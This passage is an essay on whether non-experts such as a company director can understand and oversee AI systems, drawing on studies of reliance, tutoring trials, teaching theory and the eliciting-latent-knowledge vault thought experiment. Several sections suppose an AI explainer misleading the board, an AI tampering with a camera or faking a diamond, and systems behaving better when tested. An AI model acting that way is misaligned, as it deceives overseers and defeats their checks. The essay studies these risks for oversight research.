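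A listener shows appropriate reliance if she follows advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that tried to measure this for AI advice. The most common measure, used in 16 of them, was the accuracy of the final decisions, which can be high either because people judged the advice well or because they obeyed a good adviser. Some studies also counted how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, without checking whether the AI was right.

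If the explainer is right in every test case, non-experts can get a perfect score by always agreeing with it, so the most persuasive explanation will score highest. Suppose that non-experts judge AI systems correctly 60% of the time unaided. With explanation A, they are correct 85% of the time when the explainer is right and 35% of the time when it is wrong. With explanation B, the figures are 78% and 55%. Their overall accuracy with either explanation depends on how often the explainer is right.

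| How often the explainer is right | Accuracy with A | Accuracy with B |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 85% | 78% |
| 80% of the time | 75% | 73.4% |
| 74% of the time | 72% | 72% |
| Half the time | 60% | 66.5% |

People do better with explanation A than with B if the explainer is right more than about 74% of the time. If the explainer is right only half the time, they do no better with A than unaided, but B still helps them. A test that included no wrong advice would show only the first row.

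Even with an explainer that is right 80% of the time, B can still be the better choice. In 100 decisions, people with A make 12 mistakes when the explainer is right and 13 when it is wrong. People with B make about 18 and 9. B is therefore better if following bad advice is more than 1.4 times as harmful as rejecting good advice. In the board's vote, releasing a faulty system was twenty times as bad as a needless delay. So B is the safer choice if following bad advice mostly leads to faulty releases and rejecting good advice mostly leads to delays.

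Measuring only overall accuracy would be a slow way to detect these differences. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual level of significance, researchers would need more than 10,000 decisions with each explanation to tell 75% overall accuracy from 73.4%. They would need only about 100 cases of wrong advice with each to tell 35% accuracy from 55%. They can include as many wrong cases as they like, measure accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, and then weight the two results by how often the explainer is right in practice. This assumes that people would treat the advice the same way outside the laboratory. Participants who notice that half of the advice is wrong may become more suspicious than a board member would be.

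It also helps to know what the listener thought before she heard the advice. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decided first alone and then again with the AI's help. Researchers can then calculate relative AI reliance, which is how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. They can also calculate relative self-reliance, which is how often people keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) leaves out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases don't clearly show whether the person relied on the AI.

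These shares show how A and B differ. If an explainer is right in 80 of 100 decisions and its mistakes are unrelated to hers, she will be wrong and the explainer right in 32 cases, and she will be right and the explainer wrong in 12. If she also never changes her mind when the explainer agrees with her, the accuracies above imply that she accepts the correction in 20 of the 32 cases with A and in about 14 with B. She keeps her correct answer in 7 of the 12 cases with A and in 11 with B.

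An explanation can help people use correct advice without helping them resist wrong advice. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations affected the first but had no significant effect on the second. The people tested may also differ from the people who decide, since 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used laypeople or online workers, often on tasks unrelated to their own work.

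### When nobody knows the right answer

All these measures except the rating need someone who knows the truth, either to mark the answers or to say when the explainer was wrong. There may be no such person for the release vote. Researchers can then use a substitute, but each substitute depends on an assumption that could be false.

The company can test the explainer on a similar subject whose answers it already knows. For example, it could take an AI system from two years ago, whose faults customers have since discovered, and have directors vote on it after the explainer has explained the original test results. This assumes that the old system is as hard to explain as the new one and fails in similar ways, and that the explainer treats the two alike. An AI explainer may have read about the old system's faults during its training, which would make its explanation seem more insightful than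 any it could give of the new system. Or it may have a reason to mislead the board about only the new system. Baer and colleagues knew the right answers because they had invented the classifier, and they accept that success on such artificial tasks may not carry over to real decisions.

Another option is to wait for outcomes. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* suggests this for cases where an AI teaches a person an idea that nobody can check directly. If the idea is about chess, researchers can see whether the player's rating improves. They have to assume that the outcome arrives in time to be useful and that the explanation caused it, rather than luck or practice. Chess players get a clear result after every game, but a board learns much less from its votes. In the earlier example with the good explanation, the board member releases 73 systems in 100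 and holds back 27, of which 18 are sound. If the company never releases those 27, nobody will find out that two thirds of the delays were needless. A small trial of some of them would show this, at some risk.

An auditor can get an answer sooner by inserting false statements into the explanation and counting how many the listener catches. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the system is safe, only that each inserted statement contradicts the test report. Suppose the auditor plants 20 errors, and the listener finds 12 of them along with 6 real ones. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the listener has found 60% of the real errors too, so the explanation had about 10 and the listener missed about 4.

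That is a big assumption, because a planted error may stand out by conflicting with the rest of the explanation, while a capable explainer's own mistake or lie fits everything else it has said. Somebody must also be able to confirm that the 6 unplanted errors are real. Raees and Papangelis also note that an AI can give good advice with a bad explanation or bad advice with a good one, so an auditor who alters only the reasons won't learn whether the decision-maker would notice a wrong recommendation. Afterwards, the auditor has to tell her which statements were false, or she will still believe them when she votes.

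The easiest substitute is to give another AI the explanation and the test in the listener's place. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does this to estimate how useful different explanations would be to people, because earlier work found that simulatability correlates with people's judgements of usefulness. This method assumes that the AI lacks the knowledge the person lacks and that the same things help or mislead them both.

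Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that AI stand-ins could score well while making little use of the explanation. The stand-ins had to predict the output of programs that classify texts, for example by identifying someone's profession from a short biography. The researchers chose test cases so that half of each program's answers were wrong, which meant that always giving the true profession would score 50%. On several sets of texts, a stand-in that had seen no explanation and no examples still scored above 70%, because it tended to make the same mistakes as the program. Explanations added little to the scores. In one comparison, an explanation that listed words about teeth as signs of a dentist led to the same average score as one that listed words about professors and scholarships as signs against a dentist.

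Replacing the names of the professions with labels such as "Class 1" forced the stand-ins to use what they were given. But the best "explanation" then only revealed which profession each label stood for, and contained nothing about how the program reached its decisions. Poché and colleagues recommend including an empty explanation of this kind in every such test to check whether the real ones do better.

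Using AI judges as stand-ins for people may also exaggerate how much an explanation helps. When Hong and Roth had AI judges make the same kind of predictions as their human participants, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points for the stronger judge and about 31 for the weaker one, compared with 2 for people. The comparison is rough because the AI judges also saw explanations from other models. On questions that people also answered, the judge's yes/no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

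Adak and colleagues list similar problems with simulated students, which may already know the answer, pretend to be confused, or learn at an unrealistic rate. An AI playing a retail director was trained on far more text about network security than she has read, and telling it to play her doesn't remove that knowledge. If it fails the test after receiving an explanation, the company has reason to revise the explanation before taking up the board's time, but if it passes, the company still has to try the explanation on people who know as little about the subject as she does.

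## What limits ordinary teaching

An explanation can fail because the listener can't absorb the material in the time she has, or because the explainer misjudges what she needs to hear. Psychologists studied both problems long before AI tutors existed.

### How much a learner can hold in mind

Working memory keeps a small amount of information available while a person thinks about it. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items. Nelson Cowan reviewed later experiments in 2001 and lowered the estimate to about four, because people can often remember more than their working memory alone would hold by grouping items or silently repeating them.

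One item can contain a lot, though. Few people can repeat the letters F, B, I, N, A, T, O, C, I, A after hearing them once, but someone who recognises FBI, NATO and CIA has only three things to remember. Psychologists call a familiar group like this a chunk.

William Chase and Herbert Simon showed in 1973 how much chunks help. They gave a chess master, a good club player and a beginner five seconds to look at a position from a real game, then asked them to rebuild it on an empty board. At the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master lost his advantage. This suggests that he had an ordinary working memory but recognised common arrangements, so he could remember several pieces as one item. Only three people took part, but later studies with more players confirmed masters' large advantage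 on real positions and also found a small one on random boards, where a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.

A security engineer has the same kind of advantage with a test report. When she reads that the testers gave the system no outside tools, she immediately thinks of the customers the test doesn't cover. The board member has to remember the statement, recall what a tool is, and work out whether it matters for each customer.

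John Sweller began to apply these findings to teaching in the 1980s, in what he called cognitive load theory. According to the theory, material is hard when its parts make sense only together. A list of foreign words may be long, but a student can learn each word separately. Grammar is harder because the right form of one word depends on several others in the sentence.

The board member's material is more like grammar. To work out what a 98% refusal rate implies for a particular customer, she has to consider the rate itself, the tools missing from the test, the tools this customer will connect, whether the system recognised that it was being tested, and what else would stop an attack if the system helped with one. She could learn any one of these facts in a minute. But each changes what the others imply, so she has to hold all five in mind at once, which is more than Cowan's estimate allows.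 Presenting them more slowly doesn't solve this, because she still needs all five at the end.

An explainer can remove some of the load on working memory by putting a chart's labels on the chart instead of on another page, or by using one name for a test instead of three. The load that comes from the subject itself is harder to reduce. The explainer can leave something out, as in the simplified model of tools, or the learner can practise until several parts become one chunk. Once the board member has applied "tested without tools" to a dozen customers, she no longer has to work out the consequences each time.

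Explanations that help a beginner can hinder someone who already knows the subject. In 1998, Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and Sweller found that trainee electricians at first learned more from circuit diagrams with explanations written into them, but learned more from the diagrams alone once they had gained experience. This is probably because experienced readers find it hard to ignore the text and have to match it against what they already know. So if one director is a former engineer and the others are not, a single briefing probably won't suit them all.

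In a 2010 review, Ton de Jong objected that researchers can rarely measure the theory's different kinds of load separately from the results those loads are meant to explain. When a lesson fails, they can therefore always say that it overloaded the learners. The finding about the electricians doesn't depend on the theory, but predictions about a new kind of lesson do, so a company should test those predictions on real listeners.

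### Prerequisites and time

People build new chunks from old ones, so they have to learn some things in order. Suppose the explainer wants the board member to see why a good test result might be misleading. Developers train a system by rewarding certain outputs, so it may learn to behave well in situations that resemble its training. Tests often resemble training more than customers' requests do, so the system may behave better in tests than after release. If she didn't follow the first step, she can memorise the conclusion but can't use it to judge whether a particular test has this problem.

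Small chances of misunderstanding add up over a long argument. If an argument has ten steps and the decision-maker has a 90% chance of grasping each one once she has grasped those before it, she has about a 35% chance of following it to the end. If the explainer checks every step and corrects enough misunderstandings to raise the 90% to 99%, that chance rises to about 90%. Checking takes time, which she may not have.

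Suppose she sets aside 40 hours before the vote. Marc Brysbaert combined 190 studies of reading speed in 2019 and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, so she could read about 570,000 words. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, which gives a range of 420,000 to 720,000. If the test report has 400 pages of 500 words each, its 200,000 words would take her 14 hours at the average speed, and she could read it almost three times.

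So reading speed does not prevent her from understanding the report. But 570,000 words is the most she could read in the 40 hours, and she would understand and remember much less. People read difficult text more slowly, and she also needs time for questions and practice. She will also forget some of what she learns. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables and found that relearning a list a day later took about two thirds as long as learning it the first time. People remember meaningful material better, and reviewing it over several days slows the forgetting, but the reviews also take up part of the 40 hours.

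The estimate also doesn't measure how much she could understand. Forty hours is about 1% of the nominal 3,600 hours of study in a British bachelor's degree, too little to make her an engineer, but most of a computer science degree has no bearing on her vote. If the vote depends on ten ideas that she can learn from what she already knows, she has a generous four hours for each. But if each of those ideas requires five earlier ones that are new to her, she has 60 ideas to learn and 40 minutes for each. The number of prerequisites she lacks therefore matters more than the number of words, and the explainer has to find out which ones she lacks.

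### Why explainers misjudge their listeners

Knowing a subject well makes it harder to explain to a non-expert. Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named this problem the curse of knowledge in 1989. In their experiment, one group of students forecast companies' earnings for a past year from information available beforehand. A second group saw the same information and also learned the actual earnings. The researchers then paid members of the second group according to how well they predicted the first group's forecasts. These students would have done best by ignoring the actual earnings, but their predictions were biased towards those figures. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since the bias lost them money. Trading with each other in a market reduced the bias by about half.

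Elizabeth Newton found a more extreme case in her 1990 dissertation at Stanford. She asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table and to predict whether a listener would recognise it. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half the songs, but they recognised only 3 of 120, or 2.5%. Tappers hear the melody in their heads as they tap and find it hard to imagine hearing only the knocks.

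More expertise can make the misjudgement worse. In a 1999 study, Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long beginners would take to complete a task on a mobile phone. Experts underestimated the time more than people with moderate experience did, and techniques meant to correct the error didn't help the experts. So the person who knows an AI system best may not be the right person to brief the board.

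An AI explainer has read far more than any engineer, and it seems to have a similar problem. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave 21 language models about 4,200 exam questions with the correct answers and asked how difficult each question was for students. The questions came from the American medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests, and the verbal and mathematics sections of the SAT, an American university entrance test. The study compared the models' estimates with the difficulty measured from real test-takers, using rank correlation, which is 1 if a model puts the questions in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one.

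They then asked the models to estimate difficulty while acting as a weak, average or strong student. Using any single role improved the estimates in some cases and made them worse in others. Averaging a model's estimates across the roles worked better.

| Model | Rank correlation without a role | Rank correlation averaged over roles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
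| GPT-5 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Average of all 21 models | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Among models not assigned a role, GPT-4.1 did best, ahead of the newer and more capable GPT-5. On the SAT mathematics questions, GPT-5 scored only 0.25, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.40. The models also agreed with each other more than with the students' results, and the advanced ones tended to rate questions as too easy. Li and colleagues think averaging helped because random errors cancelled out, not because the models had learned to imitate students.

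A model that answers nearly every question correctly can't use its own mistakes to predict what other people will find hard. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by more than nine in ten models. Telling GPT-5 to act as a weak student only lowered its score on the medical questions from 94.6% to 93.9%, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better when told to do the same.

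These results may make AI explainers look worse than they are in practice. The study compared the models with students' results, not teachers' estimates, so teachers might have done no better. It also gave the models no examples of real students' mistakes, which might have helped, and tested no model newer than GPT-5. Ranking exam questions for a whole population is also a different task from noticing during a conversation that one director is lost.

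### What tutoring achieves

Even so, one-to-one teaching works. In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that the average tutored student scored two standard deviations higher than the average student in an ordinary class, better than about 98% of that class. He challenged researchers to find a method for whole classes that worked as well, a challenge they still call the two-sigma problem.

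Bloom's figure came from experiments by two of his doctoral students, and later research found smaller effects. In a 2011 review of tutoring studies, Kurt VanLehn found that human tutors raised scores by an average of 0.79 standard deviations over no tutoring. This would put the average tutored student ahead of about 79% of untutored students. Computer tutors that gave feedback on each step of a problem did almost as well, at 0.76. VanLehn also pointed out that Bloom's tutored students needed a higher score than the students taught in groups to move on from each unit. Some of the two-sigma effect may therefore have come from making sure they had the prerequisites for the next unit.

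*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of a tutor built on a large language model. The trial took place in five British secondary schools in May and June 2025, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 who used Eedi's online mathematics lessons. After a wrong answer, 91 pupils received a hint written in advance for that mistake. The other 74 entered a text chat, in some sessions with a human tutor and in others with LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor read every message from LearnLM and could change or replace it before the pupil saw it.

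| Help after a wrong answer | Correct on the second attempt | Correct on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The second attempt was at the same question, so a correct answer mainly shows that the pupil had fixed her mistake. Performance on the next topic is a better test of transfer to new problems. On that measure, pupils tutored by LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those with human tutors, but the uncertainty ranged from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that the supervised AI was about as good as a human tutor, but weak evidence that it was better.

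The supervisors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 messages unchanged, and a later review found five factual errors in the whole set. Pace accounted for 44% of the supervisors' changes. LearnLM often kept asking questions after a pupil had understood or lost patience, and the supervisor stepped in. The results don't show what would have happened without the supervisors.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, September 2026) was much larger and had no supervisors. It analysed results from 2,383 people, mostly students, who took a practice version of the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate schools. Each person answered 27 mathematics or verbal questions, reviewed their mistakes for five minutes, and then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos. They then answered another 27 questions of the same kind. Former exam writers wrote new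 questions for both tests, in case the AI models had seen old ones during training.

People who watched the videos also improved by about 8 percentage points, so the tutored students' learning gain greatly overstates the effect of the tutoring. The table shows how much more the tutored students gained than the people who watched the videos.

| Section | Extra gain with AI tutoring | Extra gain with human tutoring |
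|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.86 points | 6.27 points |
| Verbal | 5.47 points | 7.52 points |
| Both | 6.15 points | 7.04 points |

An extra 6.15 points is between one and two more correct answers out of 27. Students' scores before the lesson had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so the effect was about 0.3 standard deviations. That is a large effect for a one-hour lesson, but much smaller than Bloom's two standard deviations.

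Northcutt and colleagues concluded that AI and human tutoring were statistically equivalent overall, meaning that the difference between them was very probably smaller than 4.09 points, a margin the researchers considered unimportant. That margin is generous, because it is more than half of the human tutors' advantage over the videos. The measured difference was much smaller, at 0.58 points in favour of the human tutors, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.18 points in their favour to 1.03 points in favour of the AI. For the verbal section alone, the interval reached 4.31 points in favour of the human tutors, outside that section's margin, so the trial didn't establish equivalence there.

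### How far to trust these trials

The organisations that ran the two trials had an interest in the outcome. Google and Eedi were testing their own products, and Handshake AI funded and ran StudentBench. Random assignment and automatic scoring make it harder for that interest to affect the results, and Northcutt and colleagues released their data and code. But a company may be less willing to publish a trial in which its tutor fails.

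The comparison with human tutors in StudentBench is weaker than the number of participants suggests. Only 140 sessions were with human tutors, compared with 2,139 with AI, and nine human tutors taught each section, so one excellent or poor tutor could affect many results. When the researchers grouped the human sessions that shared a tutor or a student, they had only seven groups, and one contained 102 of the 140 sessions. The overall result held when they left out each tutor in turn, but a simpler analysis that didn't adjust for students' starting scores failed to establish equivalence in either section. The advantage of AI tutoring over the videos doesn't depend on the human tutors.

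The tutors in StudentBench also used different media, with humans teaching by video call and AI tutors by text chat. A video call lets a tutor hear hesitation, and a text chat leaves the student with written solutions to reread. StudentBench therefore can't separate the effect of the tutor from the effect of the medium. The British trial used text for both human and AI tutors.

Other studies have found human tutors better in some respects. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (2026) reports that AI mathematics teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. News Anyway's *AI maths tutor keeps sixth formers working harder* (2026) describes a separate University of Cambridge experiment in which 149 students worked on problems above their level with help from a human tutor, an AI tutor called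 Khanmigo Lite, or an ordinary web search. Afterwards, 5.8% of those with a human tutor felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of those with the AI and 32% of those who searched the web. Students with the AI said they had pushed themselves harder than those with a human tutor. The experiment was small and lasted one session, and ratings of stress and effort don't show who learned more. But comfort matters more for a director than for someone in a paid study, because she can end a stressful lesson whenever she likes.

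The learners already had most of the prerequisites, which is the most important difference from the board's case. The GRE's mathematics goes no further than a second course of secondary-school algebra, so many participants were revising. They got about half the questions right before the lesson began. The researchers excluded 308 people whose first score was no better than guessing, and who may have resembled the board member most. The British pupils were working through topics from their own curriculum. Neither trial prepared adults to make a decision about a technical subject that was new to them.

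StudentBench also tested people immediately after only an hour of tutoring, so it doesn't show what they remembered a month later. Multiplying its result by 40 wouldn't predict what the board member would learn in a 40-hour week, because the first hour may go to the mistakes that are easiest to correct, and later hours may depend on ideas that take longer to learn.

### How tutors can succeed while judging difficulty badly

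Language models taught about as well as experienced tutors in these trials, which might seem to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that the models are poor at estimating what students find hard.

Part of the answer is that the AI tutors were given information about their students. In the British trial, the platform gave LearnLM the misconception behind each wrong answer. Eedi's chief impact officer, Bibi Groot, gave most of the credit to detailed information about each pupil, including the topics they had struggled with over the previous 20 weeks, according to Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer 'Reliable' Instruction, Study Finds* (2026). In StudentBench, the AI tutors received the student's complete first test, the time spent on each question, and experts' ratings of each question's difficulty, even though their instructions said they would have to judge difficulty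 themselves. Getting the same information about the board member would require testing her first, and there is no list of common misconceptions about an AI system that is three weeks old.

Tutoring probably works partly because the tutor gets feedback during the lesson. A tutor who sees a student's attempts can get the student through a chain of ten steps without predicting which one will cause trouble. Newton's tappers did so badly because they couldn't find out what the listener was hearing. If the listener had hummed the tune back after a few bars, the tapper would have known that something was wrong.

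Research on human tutors supports this explanation, because they aren't good at judging what students understand either. In his 2011 review, VanLehn cited studies of real sessions showing that tutors rarely diagnose each student's misconceptions in detail, and he therefore rejected the popular idea that tutoring works because of such diagnosis. He thought it more likely that tutoring works because students get feedback while solving a problem and help with the next step when they are stuck.

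The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* describes an experiment that tested one use of feedback. Close to 800 Taiwanese secondary-school students learned programming over five months with the same AI tutor. Half received practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, a separate program chose each problem based on how the student had done so far, how often she revised her code and how her conversations with the tutor were going. The second group did better on the final exam, probably because of the choice of problems, since the tutor's explanations came from the same model in both groups. The draft paper had not been peer reviewed. Students in both groups could also get feedback from the tutor, so the experiment doesn't show how much less they would have learned without any.

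Students may also have learned mostly from the practice, with the tutor's skill mattering little. Students in StudentBench typically answered 20 or more practice problems during the hour. In mathematics, among students with the same starting score and the same AI tutor, those who got ten more practice answers right gained about 5.6 points more, though faster learners may simply get more answers right and also gain more. Experts clearly preferred some AI tutors' lesson plans to others, but the trial found no reliable difference in how much people learned from 12 of the tutors. The cheapest, Gemma 4 31B, cost about 7 cents per session and passed the equivalence test against human tutors. Opus 5, from the model family whose plans experts liked best, ranked tenth of the 12 in learning gain, though this could easily be chance. Northcutt and colleagues had no group that practised alone with an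 answer key, so they can't tell how much the conversation added.

Feedback helps only if the explainer responds to it well. *TutorMoments-Preview*, a test by the Allen Institute for AI, uses 520 moments from real mathematics lessons. Experienced teachers judged that the student needed more help in half of them and a push to think harder in the other half. Language models told only to tutor well tended to help too much and rarely pushed. Human tutors made the right choice in 46% of the moments that called for help and 18% of those that called for a push, although the teachers had deliberately picked moments where the tutoring could have been better. An explainer that helps too much will answer a director's question before she has tried to answer it herself, and so won't find out what she would have got wrong.

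An explainer could teach the board member much of what she has to learn the way a good tutor would. It could describe three customers, ask which of them the tests cover, and go back a step if she chose wrongly. It shouldn't wait for her to say she is confused. Angel Chung, who developed the tutor in the Taiwanese experiment, told The Hechinger Report that students "usually don't know what they don't know", and the same is probably true of directors.

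This method depends on exercises that have right answers. In StudentBench, the AI tutors wrote their own answer keys, and students disputed about 11% of one tutor's mathematics answers. A mathematics student can check a disputed answer by doing the calculation. But if the explainer asks the board member whether the tests resemble what customers will do with the system, and then tells her that her answer is wrong, she can't tell whether the correction is itself a mistake.

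## What a superintelligent explainer could and could not teach

Suppose the explainer never makes such mistakes. It knows everything about the AI system, always notices when the board member is lost, and picks the most useful thing to show her next. She would learn faster than from any existing tutor, but how much faster depends on what she has to learn.

### What a perfect teacher gains

Goldman and Kearns, in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measure the difficulty of teaching by the number of examples it takes. The learner has a list of possible ideas, one of which is true. The teacher knows which one and shows her examples until only that idea fits. The teaching dimension is the number of examples that the best possible teacher needs for the hardest idea on the list. In symbols, for a list *C*,

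*TD*(*C*) = max over *c* in *C* of (min over *T* of |*T*|)

where *T* is a set of examples that fits the idea *c* and no other idea on the list, and |*T*| is the number of examples in it.

Suppose someone has ranked 1,000 requests from harmless to dangerous. The system accepts every request up to some point and refuses the rest, and the board member wants to know where that point is. The teacher can show her with two examples, the most dangerous request that the system accepts and the next one up, which it refuses. If she had to find the point herself, she would test a request in the middle and halve the range each time, which takes about ten tries. If she saw the requests in random order, she would need to see about 667 on average before both of those examples had turned up.

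Now suppose that at most one of the 1,000 requests contains a phrase that makes the system ignore its safeguards. If one does, the teacher only has to show her that request. If none does, each harmless request she sees rules out only itself. After 999 of them, the last could still be dangerous, so even a perfect teacher has to show her all 1,000, which is no better than her reading them in order.

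A claim that a system is safe resembles this second case, because it is a claim that no fault exists. Reading 1,000 requests at a minute each would take about 17 of the board member's 40 hours, and customers can send a real system far more requests than anyone could read. A superintelligent explainer could show her a fault with one example, but no practical number of examples would establish that the system has none.

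A general explanation can do better, because it rules out many possibilities at once. If she knows that a dangerous phrase would work in all 100 requests on the same topic, one harmless request from each of the ten topics is enough. But she needs a reason to believe the general claim, and the ten examples don't give her one.

The theory also assumes a much better learner than the board member, one who has the complete list of possibilities, remembers every example, draws every conclusion that follows, and knows that the examples are genuine. A board member who has never heard that a system can recognise when it is being tested can't arrive at that possibility by ruling out the others, because it isn't on her list.

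The learner in the theory also never asks why the teacher chose these examples. Suppose the board member does ask, and trusts the teacher to show her the dangerous request if there is one. She can then conclude from a single harmless request that there is none. One example has replaced 1,000, but only because she trusts the teacher. An explainer trying to hide the fault would show her the same harmless request.

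### Whether some ideas are beyond human minds

In these examples, the learner could grasp every idea on the list. A superintelligent system might have ideas that no person could grasp, however well it explained them.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be explained. A universal computer can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. People are universal in this sense too, because a person with pencil and paper can follow any program step by step. Deutsch then assumes that understanding is a kind of computation. It follows that a superior being would have no way of understanding that we couldn't also use. It might think faster and remember more, but we could make up for that with machines and patience. He regards the belief that we could never understand some parts of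 the world as no better than a belief in the supernatural.

The weakest step is the one from carrying out a computation to understanding it. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing a word of the language. In the same way, the board member could work through an AI system's calculations on paper and reach its answers without gaining its understanding. It would also take her too long. A language model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) performs roughly 200 billion operations for each word it produces, so at one operation a second she would need more than 6,000 years for the first word. Deutsch could reply that she has to run the right program in her head and not on paper, but then her working memory would limit her again.

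Colin McGinn's 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* argues that there are truths humans cannot grasp. Minds are products of biology, and a monkey may be able to grasp what a rat cannot. Nothing suggests that the human mind is an exception, so the world may have real properties for which we cannot form the concepts. McGinn assumed that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and argued that we can never find it. Introspection gives us knowledge of consciousness but not of the brain. Observing the brain doesn't help, because we perceive only things in space, and nothing of that sort seems to explain consciousness. Theorising doesn't help either, he argued, because we build our theories of the brain from concepts modelled on what we observe. He thought a different kind of mind might find the property easy to understand.

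Critics have attacked both halves of this argument. Daniel Dennett objected that an animal that can't grasp an answer can't grasp the question either, whereas we understand the question about consciousness well enough to argue over it. Deutsch would say the comparison with animals fails because people have crossed a threshold that monkeys haven't. Physicists have also repeatedly formed concepts, such as the quantum state of a particle, that resemble nothing anyone has observed.

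The board's vote doesn't depend on whether McGinn or Deutsch is right. McGinn's example relies on the peculiar way we know our own minds, and nothing similar seems to apply to network security or the faults of an AI system. Deutsch claims only that people could understand such things given enough time, and the board member has 40 hours. On the day of the vote, it makes no difference whether she ran out of time or could never have understood the idea, but the distinction affects what the company can do beforehand. If she needs more time, the company can postpone the vote, divide the material among several directors, or build a system that is easier to explain, but none of these will help if the idea is beyond human understanding.

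### Knowledge that costs too much to teach

Even when people could understand an idea, teaching it to them could cost more than a company would pay. Christiano and colleagues raise this possibility in a thought experiment where an AI guards a diamond in a vault and people judge its plans by what a camera will show.

The central part of this AI is a predictor, which takes in the camera's pictures and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The AI searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted video people would rate highly. That plan might replace the diamond with a fake, or feed the camera a false picture. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond, it must in some sense contain the information about the trick. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend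 on them, because people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

They would prefer to ask the AI what happened, so they add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can train the reporter only on simple cases, and have to hope that it will also be truthful in hard ones.

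To see how this could fail, they suppose that the person and the predictor each represent the world as a network of variables that depend on one another. The person has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A direct translator looks up the points occupied by the diamond and converts the result into the person's terms. A human simulator uses only the video and the list of actions, and answers as a person who saw them would. The two agree in simple cases, but if people make even one mistake in the training answers, the human simulator matches those answers better because it makes the same mistake.

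Harder training cases would help separate the two. A trusted person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in a way that fools an observer, and record what really happened. A reporter that imitates the observer would get the answer wrong. But a reporter that imitates an ideally thorough observer, who checks for every software flaw people know of, would pass. It would fail only when the AI exploits something nobody knows, such as an obscure fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the computer's memory.

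So people would have to learn the fact about transistors, and a superintelligent explainer could help them. But Christiano and colleagues object that, even with honest AI assistants, teaching people what a network has learned might take far more computation than training the network did. Training makes whatever changes improve the network's predictions, even if nobody can interpret them, while people accept only changes to their picture of the world that they can follow.

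This objection assumes a limit on computation. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the same AI without any safeguard, because they fear that otherwise someone will skip the safeguard and build the more dangerous version. With a hundred times as much computation, the assistants might be able to teach people everything the predictor contains. Christiano and colleagues present this difference in computation only as plausible, and they invite others to show that groups of people doing science could learn whatever a network can.

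### When the best picture has no diamond in it

If training is such an efficient way to learn, people might use it to improve their own understanding. In a proposal called imitative generalisation, a computer searches through possible changes to people's picture of the world. It estimates how well people would predict events if they adopted each change, and marks down changes they find improbable. People then adopt the best one and use it to label the hard cases. For the board member, this would be like receiving a manual refined by search to help anyone who followed it predict the AI system's behaviour as well as possible. She wouldn't have to discover anything herself, so the slowness of human science would no longer matter.

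But the best picture of the world for predicting videos may not include diamonds or robbers. A person's ontology is the set of things they use to describe the world, and Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching the AI's ontology to ours ontology identification. Someone who adopted a picture with a mismatched ontology could predict every frame of the video and still not know whether the diamond was in the room. Similarly, the board member's manual might let her calculate the system's exact reply to any request through thousands of steps, none of which involves the concept of an attack, a customer or a lie. She would then score perfectly on a test of simulatability but still have no basis for her vote.

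An AI might think in atoms where people think in solid objects, though Christiano and colleagues consider such a neat mismatch unlikely. An AI might also forecast society from principles that never refer to what any individual believes or wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about disorderly mismatches, in which the AI's representations match no concept a person would recognise. They point out that researchers who look inside large language models find some structures they can recognise and many they can't.

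This is a way teaching could fail, not a prediction that it will. In the approach Christiano and colleagues use, one person proposes a training method and another tries to describe a coherent situation in which it would fail. A single such situation, however improbable, is enough to reject the method. They chose this strict rule because a method that works on today's systems might stop working soon after systems overtake people, leaving little time to find another. They think it quite plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would go on to answer hard ones honestly, but they deny that anyone can count on it.

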